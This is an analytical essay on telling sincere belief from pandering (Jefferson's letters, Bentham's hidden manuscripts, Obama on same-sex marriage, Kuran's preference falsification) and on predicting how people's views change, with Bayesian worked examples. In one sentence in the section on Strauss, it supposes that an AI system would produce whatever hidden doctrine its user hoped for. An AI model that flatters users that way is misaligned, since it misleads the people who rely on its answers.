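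Suppose the hints are right three times in four, half of all advisers are good, the good ones are honest and the biased ones always report 1. If an adviser reports 1 and turns out to be right, the chance that she is good is

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43.

The chance that she is unbiased was 0.50 before she spoke, so telling the truth and being right has damaged her reputation. If she reports 1 and turns out to be wrong, the chance falls to 0.20. If she reports 0, the chance rises to 1, because no biased adviser in this example would report 0.

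A good adviser whose hint is 1 therefore has to choose between helping now and being believed later. Morris proves that if she cares enough about being believed later, her first report conveys no information at all. The more often good advisers report 0 regardless of the hint, the less weight the decision maker gives a 0, and the less harm a false 0 does. Good advisers therefore lie even more often. Sincere supporters of affirmative action also suffer, since nobody has a reason to believe them.

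People who say unwelcome things don't always mean them. Chen and Ishida, replying to Morris, argue that political incorrectness isn't necessarily a sign of honesty when experts have long careers to think about. A columnist whose readers pay for outrage, for instance, is pandering to them when he offends everyone else.

Elections have a similar effect. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole compare officials who face re-election with officials who don't. Each official knows which of two actions is better, while voters can only guess, and the action they guess is better is the popular one. If an official facing re-election values staying in office more than taking the action she prefers, she takes the popular action whatever she believes, so the voters learn nothing about her. An official who can't lose her job does what she prefers. Maskin and Tirole add that if candidates don't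 have to keep their promises, the promises provide no evidence about them, because every candidate promises whatever will win the election.

It helps to look for statements from times when the speaker had little to gain. Madison was eighty and retired when he explained his change of course on the national bank, which makes the explanation more credible than a campaign letter. But the officials in Maskin and Tirole's model also want to be remembered for great things, and a retired president still has a reputation for consistency to protect.

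In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. This covers pandering and a good deal of concealment. Kuran had already used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In his example, each of ten people will join the opposition only when a certain share of the population openly opposes the government. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The first person protests, but nobody follows because open opposition is then only 10 percent and the next-lowest threshold is 20.

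Then the second person has an unpleasant encounter at a ministry, and her threshold drops from 20 to 10. She joins, which brings the opposition to 20 percent. That is enough for the third person to join, and so on until nine out of ten are protesting. Seven of those nine changed what they said without any change in what they wanted. Someone who read their statements the day before would have thought the government was popular, while someone who read them the day after might overestimate how much they had hated it, because by then the government's supporters had to be careful.

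### Working the odds

After someone makes a statement, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that they believe something by how likely a believer was to make it, divided by how likely a non-believer was.

Suppose a historian wants to know whether Lisle really thought ten days were enough. He starts at even odds. Her column argues for ten, and he reckons she would have written it with probability 0.95 if she believed it and 0.80 if she didn't. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

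odds after the column = 1 × 0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.19, a probability of about 0.54

He then finds a letter to her cousin in which she calls ten days reckless. He thinks someone who doesn't believe in ten days is four times as likely to write such a letter as someone who does.

odds after the letter = 1.19 × 1/4 ≈ 0.30, a probability of about 0.23

It would take about eight columns to offset that one letter if each column were independent evidence. But the same shipowners paid for all of them, so twenty columns may be little stronger evidence than one. This could be a problem for a language model trained on everything a person wrote, because that text will express the public view far more often than the private one.

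The historian has assumed that Lisle had nothing to gain from her cousin. Suppose he learns that the cousin is the harbour physician, who has for years demanded forty days and can get her a post at the hospital. A non-believer would write the letter with probability 0.90, and a believer, who wants the post just as much, with probability 0.72. A non-believer is now only 1.25 times as likely as a believer to write it.

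odds after the letter = 1.19 × 1/1.25 ≈ 0.95, a probability of about 0.49

Lisle directly contradicted herself, and he has learned almost nothing from either statement. He would have been wrong to assume that a private statement was sincere, since he knew only that fewer people were listening.

### Acts that cost something

Acts that require sacrifice are often better evidence of sincere belief than words are. Edward Coles freed the people he had enslaved, at a large financial loss. This supports his sincerity much more strongly than his letters to Jefferson do, because a man who only wanted to seem opposed to slavery could have written the letters and done nothing more.

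But someone else may pay for an expensive signal. In *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, Maskin and Tirole describe an official who spends public money on an interest group to signal that she shares its concerns. She gets the votes, while taxpayers bear the expense.

Even when a person makes a sacrifice, it isn't always clear what the act is evidence of. Morris considers an adviser who makes the decision herself. To prove that she isn't biased, she can choose a policy further in the politically correct direction than she thinks wise, so far that no biased person would be willing to copy her. Her choice does show that she isn't biased, but it isn't the policy she thinks is best.

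When someone makes no sacrifice for a stated belief, it is harder to tell whether they hold it. People often fail to do what they think they should, like the smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes but keeps smoking. Jefferson's lifelong slaveholding is stronger evidence of what he would give up for his principles than of whether he held them.

### What Jefferson told Grégoire and Barlow

Another approach is to compare what someone told two audiences who wanted to hear opposite things. If the person told both the same thing, at least one audience got an unwelcome answer. Jefferson's letters of 1809 look like an ideal case, because he described the same book to two people.

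Henri Grégoire, a French bishop who campaigned against slavery, sent Jefferson his book on the literature of Black writers. The book disputed Jefferson's suspicion, in *Notes on the State of Virginia*, that Black people were inferior in reason. According to Monticello's catalogue of Jefferson's library, Grégoire dedicated the book to the courageous people who had pleaded the cause of Black people, and listed Jefferson among them.

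In his February reply, *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*, Jefferson wrote that "no person living" wished more sincerely than he did to see a "complete refutation" of his doubts. He said he had formed them in Virginia, where Black people had little opportunity to develop their abilities, and had expressed them with great hesitation. Whatever their talent, he added, "it is no measure of their rights", since Isaac Newton's superior understanding hadn't made him lord of anybody else. He closed by thanking Grégoire for showing him many instances of "respectable intelligence" among Black people.

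Jefferson wrote about Grégoire's book again in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow (October 8, 1809)*. He complained to Barlow, an American poet and diplomat, that Grégoire's "credulity" had led him to gather every story he could find, however weak the authority for it. Jefferson thought that all these stories together amounted to less than what he knew of Benjamin Banneker, a Black mathematician who published almanacs. But he suspected that a neighbour had helped with the almanacs, and judged from a letter that Banneker had "a mind of very common stature indeed". He told Barlow that he had sent Grégoire "a very soft answer".

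Jefferson may have been pandering to Barlow as well as to Grégoire, so we can't assume that Barlow got the truth. Grégoire had recently attacked Barlow in public over an engraving, so Barlow would have been glad to hear that Grégoire had poor judgment. Jefferson was also taking Barlow's side in the dispute, telling him that he had been right to send a "sugary answer" which Grégoire didn't deserve.

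The two letters are more useful if we compare them claim by claim. Jefferson's thanks for the examples of "respectable intelligence" look like politeness, since he told Barlow that they proved very little. His doubt about Black people's abilities looks sincere, because he expressed it in the *Notes* and to both correspondents. He insisted to Barlow that it was only a doubt and that he did not want to champion a fixed opinion. He did not discuss with Barlow whether talent is a measure of rights, so that letter is no reason to think he was insincere about that.

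His wish to see the doubt refuted is harder to assess. He had used almost the same words eighteen years earlier in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Benjamin Banneker*, where he assured Banneker that "no body wishes more than I do to see such proofs as you exhibit". The repetition makes the wish look like a formula for people who wrote to challenge him. On the same day in 1791, he also told the French philosopher Condorcet that Banneker was a very respectable mathematician, but Condorcet was a prominent opponent of slavery and would have welcomed hearing that too.

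Someone can sincerely wish for proof and still reject all the proof he is offered. Jefferson treated evidence more consistently than he described his wishes. He discounted Banneker and the people in Grégoire's book much as he had discounted Wheatley and Sancho in the *Notes*. His doubt was probably sincere, and much firmer than the word "doubt" suggests.

### Papers that nobody else saw

Jefferson sent his letters to people he might have wanted to please, so a paper that its author showed to nobody should be better evidence of sincere belief. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, left some remarkable papers of this kind.

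English law in Bentham's day punished sodomy by hanging. In *Offences Against One's Self* (1978), an essay of more than sixty manuscript pages, Bentham argued that sex between men didn't weaken them, reduce the population or threaten marriage. He wrote that he had tormented himself for years looking for a good enough reason for such severe punishment, and could find none on the principle of utility. He wrote the essay in about 1785 and suppressed it for fear of public outrage, according to its bibliographic entry.

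Bentham returned to the subject decades later and again did not publish what he wrote. Schofield (2014), the general editor of Bentham's collected works, writes that Bentham didn't dare to because he believed it would ruin his reputation. The later manuscripts stayed in University College London's collection for nearly two centuries, and the full text came out in 2014. The Conversation's *200 year old text sheds light on Uganda's homophobic bill* credits the volume with the first systematic defence of sexual liberty in modern European thought.

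Bentham very probably was sincere in opposing the hangings. Someone who approved of them would be very unlikely to write sixty pages against them, hide the pages, and take up the same cause again in old age. His conclusion also followed from principles he published willingly. His notes record his anxiety about expressing these views, which explains his silence without supposing that he was unsure.

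Private papers can still mislead about the details, because authors often write drafts with readers in mind. *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c.1780* explains that Bentham's best-known book began as the introduction to a penal code, and the essay on sodomy looks like work for a similar project. In one passage, he grants that the act is "odious and disgusting" to people who think about it. He may have felt that himself, or he may have been reassuring the readers he still hoped to have. The later manuscripts are warmer about such pleasures, which is consistent with either explanation. A single private draft could also be an exercise to see how far an argument would go, though Bentham's persistence makes that unlikely in his case.

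The case also shows that silence is weak evidence of what someone believes. When speaking would ruin them, sensible people keep quiet whether their opinion is dangerous or ordinary. Before Bentham's manuscripts came to light, someone who had read only his published books might have guessed that he shared his contemporaries' view or had never thought about the subject. We know what he thought because his papers survived. Other people presumably burned theirs, and we can't now distinguish their silence from that of people who had nothing to hide.

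### Reading for a hidden doctrine

Perhaps a careful reader could have told from Bentham's published books alone that he was hiding his real views. Leo Strauss argued in *Persecution and the Art of Writing* (1952) that many philosophers of the past gave most readers an orthodox message and left hints of their real teaching for the few who read closely. Typical hints are a blunder too crude for so able a writer, or a remark in an obscure place that contradicts what the author says everywhere else.

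Strauss illustrates this with a historian in a totalitarian country who has come to doubt the official line. The historian publishes an attack on the liberal view, which he has to describe first. Most of the book is dull, but when he gets to the heart of the liberal case he writes a few sentences that are terse, lively and better than anything the liberals wrote. The censor thinks the book is loyal, but an intelligent young reader notices that the best writing is in the liberal case.

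Writers have certainly hidden their views between the lines, and Strauss set limits on looking for them there. He wanted interpreters to begin with an exact account of what the author explicitly says, and he ruled out reading between the lines wherever it would be less exact than not doing so. But the method is hard to apply to a particular book. Quentin Skinner objected in 1969 that Strauss had protected his interpretations from criticism, because Strauss held that thoughtless people are careless readers, which meant that anyone who couldn't find the hidden doctrine could be dismissed as one of them.

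Bayes' rule makes the objection more precise. Suppose 90% of concealing philosophers leave at least one striking contradiction in a long book, and 75% of sincere ones do too, because long books are hard to write. If concealment and sincerity start out equally likely, finding a contradiction raises the probability of concealment to only about 0.55, which makes it barely better evidence than Lisle's column. Some interpreters go further and treat the pious passages as disguise and the impious ones as the author's real view. Since nothing in a book could then lower their confidence that the author was hiding something, reading it gives them no grounds for raising that confidence.

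The method could be tested on writers whose private papers we have. Interpreters would read only the published works, some by people who turned out to be concealing a view and some by people who apparently weren't, and try to identify who was concealing a view and what it was. Strauss's defenders might object that Bentham is a poor test case, since he left his opinion unpublished and may not have hinted at it in his books. That is reasonable, but it implies that some concealed beliefs can't be recovered from published books. An AI system could produce an ingenious hidden doctrine for any author on request, and sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answer they seem to want, would make it likely to find the one its user hoped for.

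### Obama on same-sex marriage

We have more evidence about Barack Obama, because he and a close adviser later gave conflicting accounts of what he had been thinking. *President Barack Obama's shifting stance on gay marriage* (Bowers, 2012) collects most of Obama's public statements on the issue.

| Date | What Obama said | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | He favoured legalizing same-sex marriages | A gay newspaper in Chicago |
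| 1998 | "Undecided" | The same newspaper |
| 2004 | He was not a supporter, "primarily just as a strategic issue" | The newspaper it had merged with |
| August 2008 | Marriage is between a man and a woman, and for him as a Christian a sacred union | The pastor of an evangelical megachurch |
| November 2008 | Marriage is between a man and a woman | MTV |
| October 2010 | He was unwilling to support it, but attitudes evolve, "including mine" | Liberal bloggers |
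| May 2012 | Same-sex couples should be able to get married | ABC News |

Obama's 1996 answer seems to reveal a belief that he later hid, but it had a welcoming audience too. Windy City Times' *1996 statement* describes the original as a typed, signed letter in which he also promised to fight efforts to prohibit same-sex marriages. Stewart-Winter points out in *Putting Obama's questionnaire in context* that when Obama's campaign faxed the statement, he was an unlikely candidate challenging a progressive incumbent in a very progressive district, and needed all the help he could get.

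The White House made the questionnaire look more important by explaining it badly. GoPride's *President Obama's view on gay marriage* (2011) reports that a spokesman first claimed someone else had filled it out. After an outcry, the White House said Obama had been expressing support for civil unions, which give couples legal rights but are not called marriages. But his answer had mentioned marriages, not civil unions.

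Obama's 2008 statements are very little evidence of what he believed about same-sex marriage. In August 2007, according to Christianity Today's *Obama Supported Same-Sex Marriage in '96*, 55% of Americans opposed gay marriage and 36% favoured it, so a candidate who privately supported it had nearly as much reason to oppose it in public as one who didn't. He gave MTV's young viewers much the same answer he had given at the church, but a presidential candidate can't tell two audiences different things, because each will hear what he told the other. Comparing opposed audiences worked for Jefferson because he could expect Grégoire not to see his letter to Barlow.

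The 2004 interview is more informative. Obama said he thought civil unions could pass, that Republicans would use the word "marriage" to divide voters, and that he was "less concerned about the name" if couples got the rights. He mentioned the word's religious associations for many voters but gave no religious objection of his own. Admitting to strategy can itself be pandering, since it lets disappointed supporters believe the candidate secretly agrees with them. Still, someone with a firm religious conviction that marriage required a man and a woman would probably have mentioned it.

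#### Timing and confessions

Obama announced his support for same-sex marriage in May 2012, when public opinion was at a pivotal point, according to MPR News' *Obama supported gay marriage all along, says former political adviser* (2015). He could have been waiting until the view was safe, or he could have been persuaded by whatever was persuading millions of other Americans, such as gay friends and relatives coming out. The exact date is even weaker evidence, because Vice President Joe Biden had just endorsed same-sex marriage on television, which left Obama with little choice.

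In a 2015 memoir, Obama's former strategist David Axelrod wrote that he had known during the 2008 campaign that Obama favoured same-sex marriage, and had advised him to conceal it, partly because opposition was strong in Black churches (reported in *Time* by Miller, 2015). After an event where he had said he opposed it, Obama told Axelrod, "I'm just not very good at bullshitting." By Axelrod's account, Obama was "fully evolved" more than five months before he announced his support, and asked his aides to find a way for him to say so, though his campaign manager warned that it could lose him North Carolina.

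Axelrod may also have shaped his confession to please an audience. By 2015, readers who approved of same-sex marriage would be pleased to learn that Obama had been on their side all along, and Axelrod had a book to sell. But he also admitted his own part in a deception, which he could have left out if he only wanted to flatter Obama.

Obama answered the same day, saying in The American Presidency Project's *Interview with Ben Smith of BuzzFeed* (2015) that Axelrod was mixing up his "personal feelings" with his "position on the issue". He said he had always wanted same-sex couples to have equal rights, and had thought civil unions could provide them without offending religious people. He changed his mind after gay friends told him that being treated differently hurt even when the rights were the same. He said it "isn't quite accurate" that he had always favoured marriage "per se". Asked about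 the old questionnaire, he called it an example of struggling with a real issue.

This reply is weaker than a denial, and it doesn't explain why he wrote "marriages" in 1996. He also had an obvious motive for giving it, since the alternative was to admit he had misled voters about his faith. But it does fit what he said in 1998 ("Undecided") and 2004 ("less concerned about the name"). That is some evidence against the view that he was a settled supporter telling a gay newspaper what it wanted to hear.

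Most likely, Obama never had a serious moral objection to same-sex marriage, and the religious reason he gave in 2008 was largely pandering. How much he cared about marriage as opposed to civil unions is much less certain. If he wanted equal rights and was fairly indifferent to the word "marriage," both Axelrod's description of him and his own could be honest. Congressman Barney Frank made a similar guess in 2011, saying Obama was probably inclined to think same-sex marriage legitimate but had found it unwise to say so as a candidate.

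### When the speaker comes to believe it

Saying something to please other people can change what the speaker thinks, although so far we have assumed that a person's beliefs are unaffected by what they say.

Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs. They then paid some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Later, the students rated the tasks from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among those who hadn't been asked to lie, −0.05 among those who had lied for $20, and 1.35 among those who had lied for $1. Festinger and Carlsmith's explanation was that $20 was enough to justify the lie, whereas students who had lied for $1 eased their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been somewhat enjoyable after all.

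That explanation now looks less certain than the effect itself. David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran a related experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Those who wrote an essay against their own view shifted towards the essay's position, compared with those who wrote about something neutral. But stressing that participants were free to refuse made no significant difference, and it should have if the cause was discomfort at lying without a good excuse.

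E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes studied something closer to ordinary pandering in *"Saying is Believing"* (1978). Participants read an ambiguous description of a man, then described him to a listener they believed either liked or disliked him. They slanted their descriptions to suit the listener. Afterwards, their own memories and impressions of the man had shifted in the same direction.

These experiments involved trivial topics or modest shifts, so they don't show that a politician could talk himself out of a deep conviction. But a career lasts much longer than an hour in a laboratory, and a columnist who defends ten days' quarantine every week has to think of reasons for it, answer critics and remember her best lines. She gets no comparable practice at defending forty. Kuran adds a slower mechanism that works on whole societies. If nobody dares to state an objection, people who grow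 up later may never think of it, and may come to sincerely believe what their parents said under pressure.

Whether someone meant what they said can therefore depend on when they said it. Lisle was pandering in her first column, but she may have believed what she wrote by her hundredth. Obama spent years defending civil unions, and may have come to find the case for them more persuasive than he did in 1996. If so, his 2015 account could be an honest description of beliefs he had partly acquired by defending them. It could also be a convenient false memory, like those the Lund researchers created with a magic trick.

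### What sincerity leaves open

Knowing what each of them sincerely believed would tell us where their further reflection would have started, but not what they would have concluded. Jefferson told Barlow that Saint-Domingue, where formerly enslaved people had founded the independent state of Haiti five years earlier, would "in time, throw light on the question" of Black people's abilities. He named evidence that might change his mind, which is unusually helpful. But he didn't say what would have to happen in Haiti for him to give up his doubt, and he had found a reason to discount every earlier example.

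A position someone argues for to please others can be closer than their sincere belief to what they would conclude on reflection. Lisle argued for ten days to please the shipowners but believed in forty. After her month with the logs, she would have settled on fifteen.

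## How far views move on reflection, and how well other people predict it

Suppose Harriet Lisle tells a friend that ships should wait forty days, and the friend wonders what she will think after a month with the logs. The easiest guess is that she will still say forty. This is the no-change baseline, which predicts that people will keep the views they have stated. It is wrong about Lisle, but it requires no knowledge of her character, so anyone who claims to understand her should be able to beat it. The baseline is harder to beat when people rarely change their minds.

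### Philosophers after eleven years

In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers asked 931 professional philosophers thirty questions, such as whether God exists and whether the mind is physical. They repeated the questions in 2020, and some of the philosophers answered both times. PhilPapers, the online philosophy index behind the surveys, compares how many people in this group gave each answer in the two years.

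| Answer | 2009 | 2020 | Fewest who can have changed their answer | Most who can have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley problem: switch | 74.8% | 67.4% | 7% | 58% |
| Free will: there is none | 14.8% | 9.5% | 5% | 77% |
| God: atheism | 78.6% | 77.2% | 1% | 44% |
| Mind: physicalism | 61.1% | 59.3% | 2% | 80% |

These are some of the larger and smaller shifts. On most questions, the balance between answers moved by less than two points, which seems to confirm the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds.

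But totals can't establish that, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If ten atheists become believers and ten believers become atheists, the totals don't change. The last two columns show how little the totals rule out. Since 78.6% were atheists in 2009 and 77.2% in 2020, at least 55.8% were atheists both times, but the other 44.2% could all have changed their answer. The share who changed is probably much closer to 1%, since so many conversions would be unlikely to balance so closely, but this is a guess about philosophers that the totals can't confirm.

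The largest shift, in willingness to switch the trolley, may come from question order rather than reflection. The 2020 survey also asked about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Among philosophers who took a side, those who saw the footbridge case first were about 12 points less likely to favor switching. If half of them saw it first, we would expect the overall share in favor to fall by about 6 points, which is how far it fell among the repeat respondents who took a side.

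### A weekend of deliberation

Most philosophers have heard the main arguments about God and free will long before anyone surveys them, but members of the public often haven't heard the main arguments about prisons or immigration. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what they would think if they had. The organizers survey a random sample of people, send them a briefing with arguments from several sides, and bring them together for a few days to question experts and discuss the issues in small groups with a moderator. The participants then answer the original survey again. This is the closest thing we have to a written reflection procedure that has been run on large numbers of people.

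About 300 people attended the first deliberative poll, a weekend of discussion about crime held in Manchester in 1994. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way of reducing crime fell from 57% before the weekend to 38% afterwards. At least 19% of participants therefore changed their answer, so the no-change baseline would have been right about at most 81% of them.

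In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a weekend in Texas at an event called America in One Room. The share of Republican participants who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live and work in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. The no-change baseline, which predicts that people keep their initial views, would have been right about at most 61% of these participants. The organizers surveyed a comparison group who stayed at home, which makes it unlikely that the news caused the shift. Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2024 that participants still differed from the comparison group a year later in how they voted. In a 2021 online version about climate and energy, with nearly 1,000 Americans, average opinion moved significantly on 66 of 72 questions.

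Organizers publicize the biggest shifts, so views on the typical question change less than these examples suggest. Organizers also choose the briefing and the experts, and different choices might have moved people's views in another direction. Even so, the contrast with the philosophers is large, and the most likely explanation is that people change their views most when the arguments are new to them. The no-change baseline should therefore be accurate for a thinker who has spent decades on a question, as Jefferson had on emancipation, and much less accurate for one who has barely considered it.

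### Frank Jackson changes sides

Some people abandon a view after decades of work on it. *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (Jackson, 1982) describes a scientist named Mary who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. If so, she didn't know everything before, and physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false. Philosophers call this the knowledge argument and have published more than a thousand papers about it.

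Jackson thought it was hard to give the non-physical features of experience, or qualia, power over the brain "without sounding like someone who believes in fairies", so he argued that they have no physical effects. This position, called epiphenomenalism, implies that the painfulness of a burn plays no part in making you pull your hand away.

Frank Jackson defended the knowledge argument again in 1986, after the philosopher Paul Churchland accused him of an elementary mistake. He changed his mind in the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, and wrote in *Mind and Illusion* that he had "capitulated".

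In the Philosophers' Magazine interview *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, Jackson explains how he came to reject the knowledge argument. He came to see his defence of epiphenomenalism as "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense". For a while he was sure that the argument went wrong but didn't know where. Eventually he decided that seeing red is representing an object as being a certain way, not standing in a relation to a special property. On this view, Mary enters a new state when she leaves the room, but she doesn't discover a new kind of property in the world.

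#### What a reader in 1982 could have known

A careful reader could have found the weak point, because Jackson pointed it out himself. He wrote that people rejected qualia mainly because they believed qualia would need a causal role, and he spent a whole section responding to that belief. Course notes from Lancaster University list the objections he answered there: that qualia obviously do cause things, that evolution wouldn't have produced something useless, and that we couldn't infer other people's qualia from their behaviour. So the reader could reasonably have predicted that if Jackson ever gave up dualism, epiphenomenalism would be the reason.

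Most of the evidence available in 1982 suggested that Frank Jackson would remain a dualist. He had been one for years before he came up with the Mary thought experiment. He found it intuitively obvious that physicalism leaves something out, and offered the argument for people who didn't share that intuition. He also had answers to the objections. If he had died a dualist, we would now cite his 1982 paper as proof of how firmly he was committed.

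The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 how strong this temptation is. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how it supposedly ended. Those readers judged that ending more likely, given the account, than other readers did, even when it was false. To test whether anyone could have foreseen Jackson's reversal, we would need readers who had never heard of it. They could read early papers by twenty philosophers, some of whom later recanted, and predict which ones did.

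A forecast that Jackson would become a physicalist would also have needed a deadline, because he did so within twenty years but not within ten. A reader who expected a critic to talk him out of dualism would have been right that he would abandon it but wrong about how. He rejected Churchland's diagnosis, and in *Mind and Illusion* he also rejects one of the most popular physicalist replies, that physical facts can guarantee what experience is like even though nobody could work it out from them. He changed his conclusion before he had found the mistake in his argument. An AI system that simulated Jackson by checking which objections he could answer might therefore have predicted that he would always be a dualist.

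The no-change baseline would still have correctly predicted part of Jackson's thinking. His 1982 paper ends by suggesting that there may be much about the world that human minds can't grasp. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he hopes this is mistaken but says we should still take it seriously.

### Guessing what other people think

Predicting a reversal years ahead is hard, but people struggle to predict even the views that others hold now. Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to estimate how their colleagues would answer the 2009 survey, and the estimates were quite inaccurate. Knowing some of a philosopher's answers gives only limited help in predicting the rest. In the 2020 data, whether a philosopher believes in God explained 3.5% of the variation in their other answers, and the ten most informative answers together explained only 11.9%.

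People who share a life with someone might predict their views better than colleagues do, and doctors rely on them when a patient can't decide. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical cases and their relatives or other representatives guessed the answers. Pallimed's *Accuracy of surrogate decision making* (2006) reports that the two agreed 68% of the time, and between about 58% and 70% depending on the case. Representatives whom the patient had chosen did no better than those whom the law would have appointed.

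Two people who answer yes or no at random agree half the time, so 68% is not impressive. Guessing that a patient wants what most patients want is a harder baseline to beat. William Smucker and colleagues tested this with elderly patients in 2000 and found that the most common preference predicted a patient's choices about as well as the patient's chosen representative did. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler proposed predicting a patient's wishes from those of similar patients. AI predictors of patients' wishes build on the same idea.

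In a 2001 study of 361 elderly patients and their representatives, Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found one source of the errors. The representatives' predictions were closer to what they would want for themselves than to what the patient wanted. Projecting one's own wishes can be reasonable, since people who are close often want similar things, and it led the representatives to the right answer more often than assuming the opposite would have.

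The evidence is mixed on whether discussing a patient's wishes in advance helps someone else predict them. In a 2001 randomized trial, Peter Ditto and colleagues had some patients complete a written directive and then discuss it with the person predicting their wishes. The discussions didn't make the predictions more accurate. Mi-Kyung Song and colleagues tested a longer conversation in 2015 with 210 dialysis patients and their representatives. A trained nurse asked what the patient understood about the illness and hoped for, and the pairs who had this conversation were more likely to agree about the goals of care two months later. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because agreeing about goals may be easier than agreeing about whether to use a ventilator in a particular case.

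All these studies treat the patient's stated preference as the correct answer. A patient who feels well and fills in a form about a future stroke hasn't reflected on it for long, and might choose differently after living with the consequences. The relatives' 68% accuracy therefore measures how well they predict a stated view, and they could be more or less accurate about a considered one.

### Predicting one's own changes

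People seem to underestimate how much they themselves will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past decade or how much they would change in the next. At every age, people reported a good deal of past change but predicted little future change. In one part of the study, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite musician perform in ten years, while others would pay only $80 to see their favourite from ten years ago perform now.

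A writer in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, objected that the study relied on what people remembered about their past selves. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, the gap could come from bad memories rather than bad forecasts. The Lund experiments show how easily people misremember their own opinions.

Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used an American survey that followed the same adults for about twenty years. At each stage, people rated their life satisfaction and predicted their rating in ten years. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people either predicted correctly or expected too much change.

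Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) used the same data in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that Harris and Busseri had compared averages, which can hide individual changes, just as the average height of all the lifts in a skyscraper hardly varies although every lift is moving. They measured how far each person's rating moved in either direction and found that people had underestimated this movement by an average of 0.15 points on a scale that goes up to ten. In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) stood by their original finding.

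Quoidbach and colleagues are right that individuals can change while the average stays the same, but their comparison of predicted and actual change has two problems. First, a person can predict as well as possible and still appear to underestimate change. Suppose a woman knows that her satisfaction is equally likely to rise or fall by two points. Her best single guess is that it will stay the same, so her predicted change is zero, but her actual change will be two points. Second, ratings vary from day to day for no lasting reason. This adds to the actual change but not to the predicted change, because people make the rating and the prediction in one sitting. The effect is only 0.15 points, so either problem could explain much of it.

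The same confusion can arise with opinions. Someone might reasonably predict that she will still hold any particular one of her views in ten years, but it would be unreasonable to predict that she will still hold them all.

### Why raw accuracy misleads

Suppose a person holds 100 views, and 15 of them change after a year of reading and discussion. The no-change baseline is right about the other 85. A predictor who knows the person well flags 20 views as likely to change, and 8 of those do.

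| | Changed | Stayed the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 73 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The predictor is right about 81 of the 100 views (8 that changed and 73 that didn't), so it is less accurate than the baseline, which uses no information about the person and always predicts no change. But 40% of the views it flags do change, compared with 15% if it flagged views at random. It also identifies 8 of the 15 changes, all of which the baseline misses.

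Which score matters depends on what somebody will do with the prediction. If they have to predict each view separately and every mistake is equally bad, they should go by accuracy. They should then predict that every view will stay the same, because even a flagged view has a 60% chance of doing so.

An editor reissuing a philosopher's essays is in a different position. She has time to ask the author about 20 of the 100 views. She can expect to find 3 that the author has given up if she picks at random, but she will find 8 if she uses the flags. She should care about how many flags are correct and how many changes they catch. An assistant deciding when to check with its user before acting on an old instruction has the same problem.

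Sometimes one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The baseline misses 15 changes and raises no false alarms, while the predictor misses 7 and raises 12 false alarms. The predictor is therefore better when a missed change is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. The kind of mistake also matters for patients, but the 68% figure doesn't distinguish relatives who would continue unwanted treatment from relatives who would stop treatment the patient wanted.

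If the user can work with probabilities, the Brier score is better than any of these. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Someone who knows only the overall rate gives every view a 15% chance of changing and scores 0.128. If the predictor gives flagged views a 40% chance and the rest 9%, it scores 0.112. The predictor was less accurate than someone using the overall rate only because measuring accuracy meant converting its probabilities to yes or no.

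All these scores measure only whether a view changed, but on many questions we also need to predict the new view. For example, the prediction that Jackson will stop being a dualist leaves open what he will believe instead.

### How steady are the answers?

People's answers to a question can change even when their minds have not. The political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions about policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed coins. Answers given four years apart matched about as often as answers given two years apart, whereas they should have matched less often if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion and were answering more or less at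 random. Christopher Achen later replied that vague questions could produce the same pattern in people who did have opinions.

Inconsistent answers limit how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose we ask Lisle the same yes-or-no questions twice in one week, with no new arguments in between, and 80% of her answers match. The maximum accuracy for predicting her answers could be higher than 80%, depending on why some of them changed.

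- She may have a settled view on every question and occasionally misstate it. If she gives her settled answer with probability *a*, her two answers match with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². This equals 0.80 when *a* is about 0.89, so a predictor who knew all her settled views would be right 89% of the time.
- She may be completely steady on 60% of the questions and toss a mental coin on the rest. Her answers then match 60% + 20% = 80% of the time, and the best possible predictor is also right 80% of the time.

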